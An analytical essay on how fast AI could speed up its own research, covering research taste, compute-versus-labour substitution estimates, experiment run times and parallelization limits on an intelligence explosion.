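These results will date quickly, and long tasks are becoming difficult to test. Anthropic reports that the evaluation group METR found Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. By November 2026, the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newer models may also have learned the answers to tests built on published research during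 their training.

### Is research taste a lasting bottleneck?

Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but in June 2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in its judgement when it had to choose goals. One employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 had often expected such a gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on these interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from other firms and nonprofits. The sample isn't representative, because the interviewers looked for people who had published or thought deeply about AI that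 improves AI.

Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to help with programming first, then to work more independently, and eventually to make scientific discoveries. Both optimists and sceptics distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, but they disagreed about how different the two are. A scientist at one leading company thought that a model which is really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". Agents now write most of the code at such companies, yet Anthropic still found the gap in choosing goals, so the difference seems to be larger than the scientist expected. A professor predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them.

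People use "taste" to mean choosing a problem that matters, guessing which of two ideas will work, or knowing when to give up. AI may learn these skills at different rates, so whether taste remains a bottleneck depends partly on which skill is meant.

Anthropic has tested something close to the last of these. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour that wasted time. It gave various models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

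Those percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so even a mediocre alternative would often win. A fair comparison would also need moments when the researcher was right and the model would have suggested something worse. The improvement between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. But the judge that scored them was from the same family of models, and it may favour proposals that resemble its own.

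*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, and in some cases did better than human experts. A lab with forty ideas but only enough chips to test ten could use such predictions to choose among them. It would still need another way to judge whether the forty ideas were worthwhile and whether a higher benchmark score was the right goal.

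OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers suggest that agents have recently begun to contribute new research ideas. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that researchers' edge in ideas would last. These are the impressions of employees at a company with an interest in the result, and "helped generate" could mean anything from a decisive suggestion to a useful conversation.

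Anthropic argues that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes, but concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems. Some parts of taste should be easier to train than others. If a model predicts which of two small experiments will do better, the lab can check the answer within days and repeat the exercise thousands of times. A lab that follows a model's recommended research direction for two years gets only one result at the end, and never learns what the other directions would have produced. Taste in small decisions is therefore probably becoming less of a bottleneck already, while taste in large ones could remain a bottleneck for considerably longer.

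Anthropic thinks that AI would speed up research a lot even if it remained short on taste. Most progress, it argues, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5 percent of researchers' time and agents do everything else, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 20. With agents ten times as fast as people, the overall speedup would be about 7.

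Those numbers are based on the assumption that everyone who used to write code can set directions instead, and do it equally well. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each spend 5 percent of their time on direction, which is equivalent to five people doing it full time. To reach the ceiling of 20, all 100 would have to work only on direction. If only ten of them have good taste, the lab can raise the amount of good direction only from five full-time people's worth to ten. Research then goes only twice as fast, however quickly the agents work, unless each project can manage with less direction than before. The speedup therefore depends on how many people have good taste at least as much as on how much time direction takes now.

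A lab can also get by with less taste if it can run more experiments. The team with forty ideas had to choose only because it had enough chips to test ten. With four times the chips, it could have tested them all and kept whatever worked. Anthropic's agents may have gained some of their advantage in the supervision project by making many attempts. Mediocre judgement does less harm when failed experiments take little compute, but every failed experiment still uses chips that could have tested a better idea.

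## Does a shortage of computing power limit what more AI researchers can do?

A lab can add research labour within minutes by starting more agents, but this doesn't give it more chips. If every promising idea needs a large test run, the extra agents will mostly wait for hardware. If they can replace many of those runs with careful thought and small tests, research could speed up a great deal on the chips the lab already has. Economists measure how easily research labour can replace experimental compute by the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. Published estimates range from about zero to about 2.6.

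### What experimental compute buys

Roughly two thirds of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to R&D other than final training runs, the ones that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $1.8 billion on running models for users and about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which only about $500 million paid for final training runs. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), and models that companies never release.

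The OpenAI estimate is rough. It is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other research.

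Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. Only MiniMax's share is high enough to fit that idea, and three companies are too few to settle it.

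Anthropic also spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while somebody debugs a failed job, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of spending.

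Compute budgets are growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But agents are also using more of the chips. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. If this continues, agents will soon compete seriously with experiments for hardware.

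### A cap on progress when compute is fixed

The constant-elasticity formula can show what happens if labour keeps growing and the chips don't. Let K be experimental compute and L be research labour, from people and agents together, and set both to 1 at today's level. Let a be compute's share. Then

research output = (a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The share a describes how much compute matters at the moment. If a is one half, a one percent increase in either compute or labour alone raises output by half a percent.

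Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and only a is left inside the brackets. Output can't rise above

cap = a^(−σ/(1−σ))

This is the same ceiling as for a lab whose people can't move to the slow tasks. Here, the labour that agents free up can't turn into chips. With a at one half, the formula gives these speedups:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
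| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |

Whether σ is 0.7 or 1 hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it matters a lot with a thousand times. The cap of 512 is nearly irrelevant in practice, because a lab with a σ of 0.9 and a million times the labour would still work less than 100 times as fast as before.

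One half is a convenient value for a, but it may be too low. If a lab spends each dollar where it does the most good, a should equal compute's share of the research budget. MiniMax and Z.ai, the only two companies for which Epoch AI could separate out staff costs, both spent at least two and a half times as much on R&D compute as on staff. Excluding the final training runs, compute is still about 70 percent of the total. At that share, the cap for σ = 0.7 drops from 5 to 2.3, and the cap for σ = 0.9 drops from 512 to about 25.

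Those staff costs include people who do no research, and excluding them would raise *a* further. But a lab that can't find enough excellent researchers at any salary will spend less on them than they are worth, so *a* is lower than its budget implies. I would not rely on any particular value of *a*.

A lab can run more AI researchers without adding chips if its algorithms become more efficient. Whitfill and Wu (2025) model this effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. If algorithms become twice as efficient, each copy of the system needs half as much inference compute, so the lab can run twice as many copies, and those copies improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu hold everything else constant, including the chips for experiments.

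In their model, the speed at which algorithms improve is

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research output from the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether proportional improvements get easier (above 1) or harder (below 1) as algorithms get better. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

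If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, F eventually stops growing because the supply of experiments limits it, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ did exceed 1, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so for them the prospect of explosive growth depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

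### Estimating σ from what four labs bought

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. A lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will shift towards compute, and σ determines how far. At σ = 0.5, it raises its compute per researcher by a factor of about 1.4. At σ = 2.6, it raises it by a factor of about six. Written as a regression, this is

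ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. With 27 yearly observations, and an adjustment for lasting differences between the companies, the slope came out at 2.58. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes, and no cap would apply.

Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. If leading models become ten times as expensive to train, so does a near-frontier experiment. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

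The same purchases lead to opposite answers depending on whether we price compute or experiments. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when an input is a good substitute for labor. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, which is how buyers respond when they can't easily replace something that has become more expensive.

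The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had headcounts that didn't separate researchers from other staff, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job postings and salary websites. The figure for research compute is the weakest. They assumed that every lab used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute in 2024 for every dollar it spent on final training runs. An error of that kind doesn't affect the estimates if it stayed the same over the decade, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio drifted.

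The assumption is especially awkward for the frontier version because it treats the number of frontier experiments per lab as constant. It also means that the regression's outcome variable comes directly from training compute, which the regression controls for. The frontier version accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, but one would expect a close fit from that construction.

Whitfill and Wu ran several checks on their estimates of σ. Using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, gave 2.30 for the compute version and almost exactly zero for the frontier version. Starting in 2020 gave 1.49 and −0.77. Using local wages to correct for the possibility that something else drove both prices and purchases gave 2.77 and 0.13. Changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the estimate for the compute version to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe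 all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from substitutes to complements, though it is too close to the dividing line at σ = 1 to tell which is right. With a at one half, σ = 0.89 would imply a cap of roughly 300.

Labs may also have bought chips for reasons mostly unrelated to relative prices. Larger models performed better, investors supplied the money, and labs could buy hardware faster than they could hire. In that case, the slope of the line mostly reflects a decade of scaling up.

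### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Whitfill and Wu do not settle which version is right. They note that if the compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is only modest evidence for the frontier version, because adding a control to a flawed regression can also make it worse.

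The underlying question is how small an experiment can be and still be informative. The researcher whose rule skips text that the model has already mastered could test it on a model a thousandth the size of the company's best one. If that test reliably shows whether the rule will help, she can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-sized run. How severe the bottleneck becomes depends on whether that fraction can keep shrinking. Her tests will get more expensive with each new generation of models if a thousandth is always the smallest useful size, but cheaper every year if the smallest useful size stays the same in absolute terms.

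Some improvements are hard to see in small models. The transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with model size, so a lab that tested only tiny models would have underrated the transformer. Other changes have similar effects at every size, and researchers can often train a series of small models and extend the trend to larger ones. Agents might supply better judgement about when such a trend will hold, which would be a way of replacing compute with labour.

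Better algorithms ease the shortage only if experiments stay at the same level of capability. In that case, a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model lets a lab run twice as many experiments. But a lab that wants the best possible model will also use the method in its largest training run, with the same number of chips as before, and get a better model. An experiment at one percent of that run's size still takes one percent of the chips. Because the efficiency gain applies equally to experiments and to the largest run, it cancels out of the ratio of research compute to training compute.

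A lab can avoid this limit if it stops enlarging its best model for a while. It could train models of the same capability with fewer and fewer chips and use the chips it saves for experiments. The lab would give up some immediate capability for faster research, which a company with close competitors might not want to do.

If better algorithms do reduce the compute that experiments need, σ matters much less to whether an explosion is possible. In the model above, an improvement in A would then raise both inputs together. Doubling both doubles research output at any value of σ, so the condition for explosive growth returns to φ + λ above 1, even if compute and labour are strong complements. But the improvements would have to help experiments about as much as they help agents. A method that only reduces the compute needed to run finished models would increase the number of agents without allowing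 more training experiments.

### The case from manufacturing and its critics

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, people making this argument had to use numbers from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that experiments and insight are probably complements in AI research, as labour and capital seem to be in much of the economy, but acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI. As an example, they used a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They thought even this value would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

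Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes this argument and tries to reconstruct it. If *a* is one half and σ is about 0.7, progress could never be more than five or six times as fast as today, and it would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Other estimates from the wider economy imply caps of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson calls the argument the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but thinks σ is higher for AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1.

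Part of his reply is that the manufacturing figure may not hold far outside the range in which it was estimated. The studies behind such figures often cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This makes the sceptics' figure less reliable, but it gives no reason to expect the true figure to be higher, and the bottleneck could be tighter at the extremes.

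Davidson's point about quality is stronger. Factory data show what happens when a firm adds more workers, but an AI lab might also get smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is roughly right, replacing the staff with researchers as good as some who already exist would be enough to reach the maximum speedup that σ = 0.7 allows for unlimited labour. But eight guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, and the respondents were guessing at the point in dispute.

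Bottlenecks also ease over time. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms find new ways of working that use more of whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that very fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks, while an industry takes decades. The higher long-run estimates might therefore apply to them almost immediately. But learning which new way of working is better may itself require experiments.

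Davidson uses an example he credits to Ryan Greenblatt to show that labour can, in principle, completely replace compute. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment without running it by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson calls this a toy example, and it is hard to see how it helps a real lab, because the AI researchers would also run on chips and would need far more of them than the experiment would.

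He puts more weight on the argument that the caps themselves are too low to believe. With abundant labour, a lab could stop bad runs early, design each experiment better, test ideas on smaller models and tune every layer of its software. A washing-machine factory has few such options. After talking to AI researchers about these options, he considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These judgments are informed intuition rather than measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

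Davidson also objects to treating research as a chain with one weakest link. There may be several routes to better AI, such as small experiments, better software around existing models, or models that generate their own training data, and a lab needs only one route that uses little compute. He argues against the frontier version by comparing the world's supply of compute with the largest training runs. The supply has grown much more slowly, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a lot over the same decade and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

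He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the compute bottleneck, meaning that algorithms improve enough within a year for the same hardware to do at least 100,000 times as much work. He also thinks the bottleneck would have little effect early on, since values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results at first. That holds for a tenfold increase in labour, which gives a speedup of 2.8 if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 if it is 1. But a thousandfold increase gives speedups of 10 and 32, which is already a large difference for anyone trying to prepare.

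### Does the formula fit the last decade?

A separate objection is based on the history of the field. Between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, and 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while research labour at the frontier grew perhaps a thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, this uneven growth should have left one of them nearly worthless.

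Suppose that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012 and that σ in the formula was 0.7. After growth like that, compute's share would have fallen to less than 1 percent. Labs would have so many chips per researcher that they would hardly pay for more, and labour would be the bottleneck. Adding unlimited researchers today could then speed up progress by a factor of about 100,000. But labs actually spend more on compute than on almost anything else.

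If instead compute and researchers matter equally now, then compute's share in 2012 was over 99 percent, and an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have sped up the field by less than 2 percent. That is also hard to believe, given how much people achieved in those years with better ideas on the same hardware. A σ close to 1 avoids both implausible results because the shares then hardly change.

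Davidson interprets this evidence to mean that a simple version of the formula needs a σ above about 0.83, but that lower values are also viable if the formula counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute.

The number of such experiments that a lab can run has changed much less than its raw compute, and may have fallen. If effective labour grew about tenfold relative to experiments, then at σ = 0.7 experiments' share would have risen from 50 to about 73 percent. Experiments would then be scarce and researchers still useful, which is how people at the labs describe their situation.

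So the historical argument is strong against one version of the bottleneck but weak against the other. Both sides also have reason to doubt that a single σ can describe the whole range. The formula is symmetrical, so if progress is capped however much labour is added, it must also be capped however much compute is added. Yet evolution produced intelligence through enormous trial and error with no researchers, and a lab with few staff can always run its existing experiments at a larger scale. An asymmetric model might fit better, in which more compute always helps but extra labour stops helping once nobody can design the experiments any better.

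That alternative also implies, oddly, that if labour and compute grew in step for long enough, additional researchers would eventually contribute nothing. This may be true, but no field of science has obviously reached that point.

The formula also gives research output only for the chips and labour available at one moment, and leaves out how the resulting ideas later affect both. A low σ therefore means that a sudden influx of agents would bring a limited immediate gain. Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on how much more work each discovery allows the same chips to do, and on how much harder the next discovery is to make.

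### An experiment that could measure σ

Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate σ with randomised trials instead of inferring it from what labs chose to buy. A lab could take a large set of similar research problems and randomly assign each one to a team with a particular number of agents and amount of compute for experiments. Some teams would get more agents, some more compute, and some both. The lab would then measure how much each team's best method reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

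A trial needs large differences in labour between teams to distinguish similar values of σ. When a is one half, giving a team ten times the labour would speed it up 2.9 times if σ is 0.9 and 3.2 times if σ is 1, which is too small a difference to detect in any realistic trial. With a thousand times the labour, the speedups would be 16.6 and 32, and only 2 if σ is 0.5. Labs could never have hired a thousand times as many people for a trial, but they can run a thousand times as many agents on a few problems. They would have to count the chips that the agents use, because otherwise the teams with more agents would also have more compute that went unrecorded.

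Such a trial would still not address the dispute over frontier experiments if it tested every method only on small models. To address it, the lab would have to test the winning methods at close to full size, and each test could cost as much as a major training run.

It might be cheaper to start with old records. A lab that has trained several generations of models knows which ideas that looked good in small runs also helped in large ones. It could find the smallest run that still predicted the large result, and check whether that minimum size grew from one generation to the next. If the minimum stayed the same while the models grew a hundredfold, small experiments can keep guiding large ones, and the compute version is closer to the truth. If the minimum also grew a hundredfold, additional agents will soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

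## How much does waiting for experiments to finish slow research?

A lab with more chips can do more computing, but it doesn't necessarily get its answers sooner. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, around 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. But if a lab ran all 70 at once at an even pace, none would finish until the 90 to 100 days were over.

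Putting every chip on a single run would shorten it, though probably by much less than a factor of 70. Training adjusts the network in a long series of small steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. More chips can share the work within a step, but they can't start the next one early. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of an experiment. He argues that more computing power lets a lab run more experiments at once, but that compressing each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Extra research agents don't shorten the wait either.

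### How long the slow processes take

The waits range from seconds to decades. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the examples of redesigning the software around a model (seconds), designing better pre-training (months) and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips (decades). Tests on small models take hours or days. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents had 12 hours to improve existing models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, so every test had to fit within that time.

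Final training runs can take three months or more. There is little public data on how long large tests take, or on the length of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report how long their pre-training and reinforcement learning take.

Final runs have also been getting longer. Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models in 2025 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. They expect this growth to stop around 2027, because a run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile.

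The limit comes from a simple trade-off. Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so a lab that waits a year can do about four times as much with the same money. If it wants the best possible model by a certain date, it can start early and train for longer, or start late with better methods and hardware. In the simplest version, a run of L years is worth

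L × e^(−gL)

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, here about 1.4. This is largest when L = 1/g, or 8.6 months, which is also their central estimate. Their range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The same formula implies that if algorithms improved at ten times their current pace, the best length for a run would fall to about one month, because a longer run would be out of date before it finished. Labs therefore choose long runs partly because of the present speed of research. But a lab that cuts its runs to a month does less computing in each unless it adds chips.

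### A seven-day research cycle

Suppose an experiment takes two days of human work and then five days to run. If agents eliminate the human work, the cycle falls from seven days to five, a speedup of 1.4 times. A team can then complete 73 cycles a year instead of 52. Using better agents, or more of them, can't shorten the cycle further as long as the run takes five days.

The team could also shorten the runs. It could use a smaller model and finish each run in a day, or watch for failures and stop half of the runs after one day, which would reduce the average run to three days.

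| Runs | Cycle with two days of human work | Cycle with no human work | Speedup over the original, with no human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All run for five days | 7 days | 5 days | 1.4 |
| Half stop after one day | 5 days | 3 days | 2.3 |
| All take one day | 3 days | 1 day | 7 |

Automation makes shorter runs more valuable. Cutting the run from five days to one makes the human team 2.3 times as fast and the automated team five times as fast. Agents can also help shorten runs, for example by stopping a failed one overnight. But early results can mislead, just as results from small experiments can. A method that starts slowly but ends up ahead would look like a failure after a day.

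More efficient training also reduces the wait. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the computation. On the same chips, such a training run could in principle finish in a fiftieth of the time. But Magic then used ten times as much computation to train a better model.

Improving an existing model avoids the long pre-training run. The agents in *RSI-Master* started from models that other companies had pre-trained, so a round of improvement took half a day instead of months. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way to avoid long runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. Some changes, such as a new network design, usually require training a new model.

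### Running trials side by side

Running tests in parallel saves time only when no test depends on another's result. Suppose a training method involves four decisions with five options each, and every test takes five days. If the decisions don't affect one another, a lab can test all 20 options at once and combine the best ones after five days. If the best option for each decision depends on the earlier choices, the lab needs four rounds of five tests, which take 20 days. It could finish in five days by testing every combination at once, but that takes 625 tests instead of 20. Each additional decision with five options would multiply the number of combinations by five.

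Trammell considers an extreme case in which a lab has enough chips to try every possible model and keep the best. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Experiments with small groups of agents give mixed results. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked on different parts of training a small language model and shared what they learned. The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. They may have saved proportionally more calendar time, since they ran their experiments concurrently. In a second test, the teams found a useful change that the single agent did not propose in 100 attempts.

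In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on the one that involved training a small language model. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could launch several training runs at once did no better than agents that ran them one at a time, and sometimes did worse. One agent started three jobs, got empty logs, and scored zero. That failure reflects the agent's skill more than the research problem, and newer agents may manage such jobs better.

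### How many researchers can work at once?

Counting AI systems, a lab may soon have far more researchers than any previous organisation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so those chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for error. This assumes that AI systems reach expert level and need about as much computing power to run as today's.

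Trammell argues that standard growth models exaggerate what such a workforce could do. In these models, doubling the number of researchers needn't double the pace of progress, but each doubling raises the pace by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Enough researchers could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

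The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or agents divide up research, carry it out simultaneously and put the results together. Software that coordinates teams of agents is another example. In his model,

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that parallelization technology can handle)

If a lab has 20 million agents but can coordinate only 50,000, it makes progress at the rate of 50,000. It would speed up immediately if it could coordinate more of them, but not if it only doubled their number.

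The effect of full automation depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research input, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard models hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. We therefore can't tell from past growth rates whether an explosion will happen. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past growth contains little information about the ceiling.

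AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. His argument applies mainly to the number of researchers. Smarter agents could need fewer rounds of experiments because they choose better ones, even if no more agents can work at once.

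Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, did something close to this on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for chips and formalising mathematics. Each agent worked for 12 hours. When the agents worked independently, the best of 50 achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain achieved by the best of 100. Wang and colleagues also tried single large teams with a shared forum on four of the tasks, and on all four a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. Since reorganising the same number of agents improved their results, the way they are organised is a modest form of parallelization technology.

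Having more agents attempt the same problem independently probably brings rapidly diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it, so using 10,000 times as many agents less than doubles the gain. A real lab would do better by giving its agents different problems, as long as it had enough problems that didn't depend on one another.

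Extra time doesn't always help. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while two agents working together for six hours did clearly better. But they mostly used a fairly small model, which may have been unable to find further improvements. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a contest to improve the training of a small language model, the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap to the human record after a day and 82 percent after 8.7 days. Stronger agents may be better at building on their earlier results, in which case the number of rounds of experiments they can fit into a month matters more.

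### Why the time per round shapes acceleration

Ord asks how the length of these rounds affects a feedback loop in which better AI finds further improvements faster. He calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the "generation time". Common models omit it and treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement helped immediately. Under some assumptions, capability in these models reaches infinity on a particular date, as incomes do in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario.

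If every round of research takes the same amount of time, capability cannot become infinite by any given date. For example, if each round takes three months, a lab completes four a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, even if every round squares it. The same is true if rounds keep getting shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

To reach infinity, the lab would have to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. But if the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, the total grows without limit and the lab never reaches infinity, even though every round is shorter than the last. Ord proves that the lab will reach infinity in a finite time if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total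 and the improvements add up to an infinite one, so the size of each improvement matters little.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to nearly zero. Some loops are already very short, but they improve only a small part of the system. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning the software around itself, without changing the underlying model, would probably soon run out of improvements. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens generation times, then settle into steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

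That steady growth could still be extremely fast. If each round makes AI 50 percent better, AI becomes 1.5 times as good in a year with one round, about 5 times as good with four, and about 130 times as good with twelve. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into every year. For anyone preparing for such changes, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether the growth curve ever becomes vertical, but Ord doesn't estimate that length.

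Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much training new models delays acceleration. His central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the lab uses to make training twice as fast instead of making the model more capable, so acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer.

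The delay is much greater if full automation arrives suddenly, before labs have shortened their training runs. Davidson simulated a case in which software initially improves about ten times as fast as today and the first model takes 100 days to train. Retraining lengthened the explosion from five months to 16. When the first run took 30 days instead, the explosion lasted ten months. With software improving that fast, the trade-off behind Emberson and Edelman's nine-month limit would favour the shorter run.

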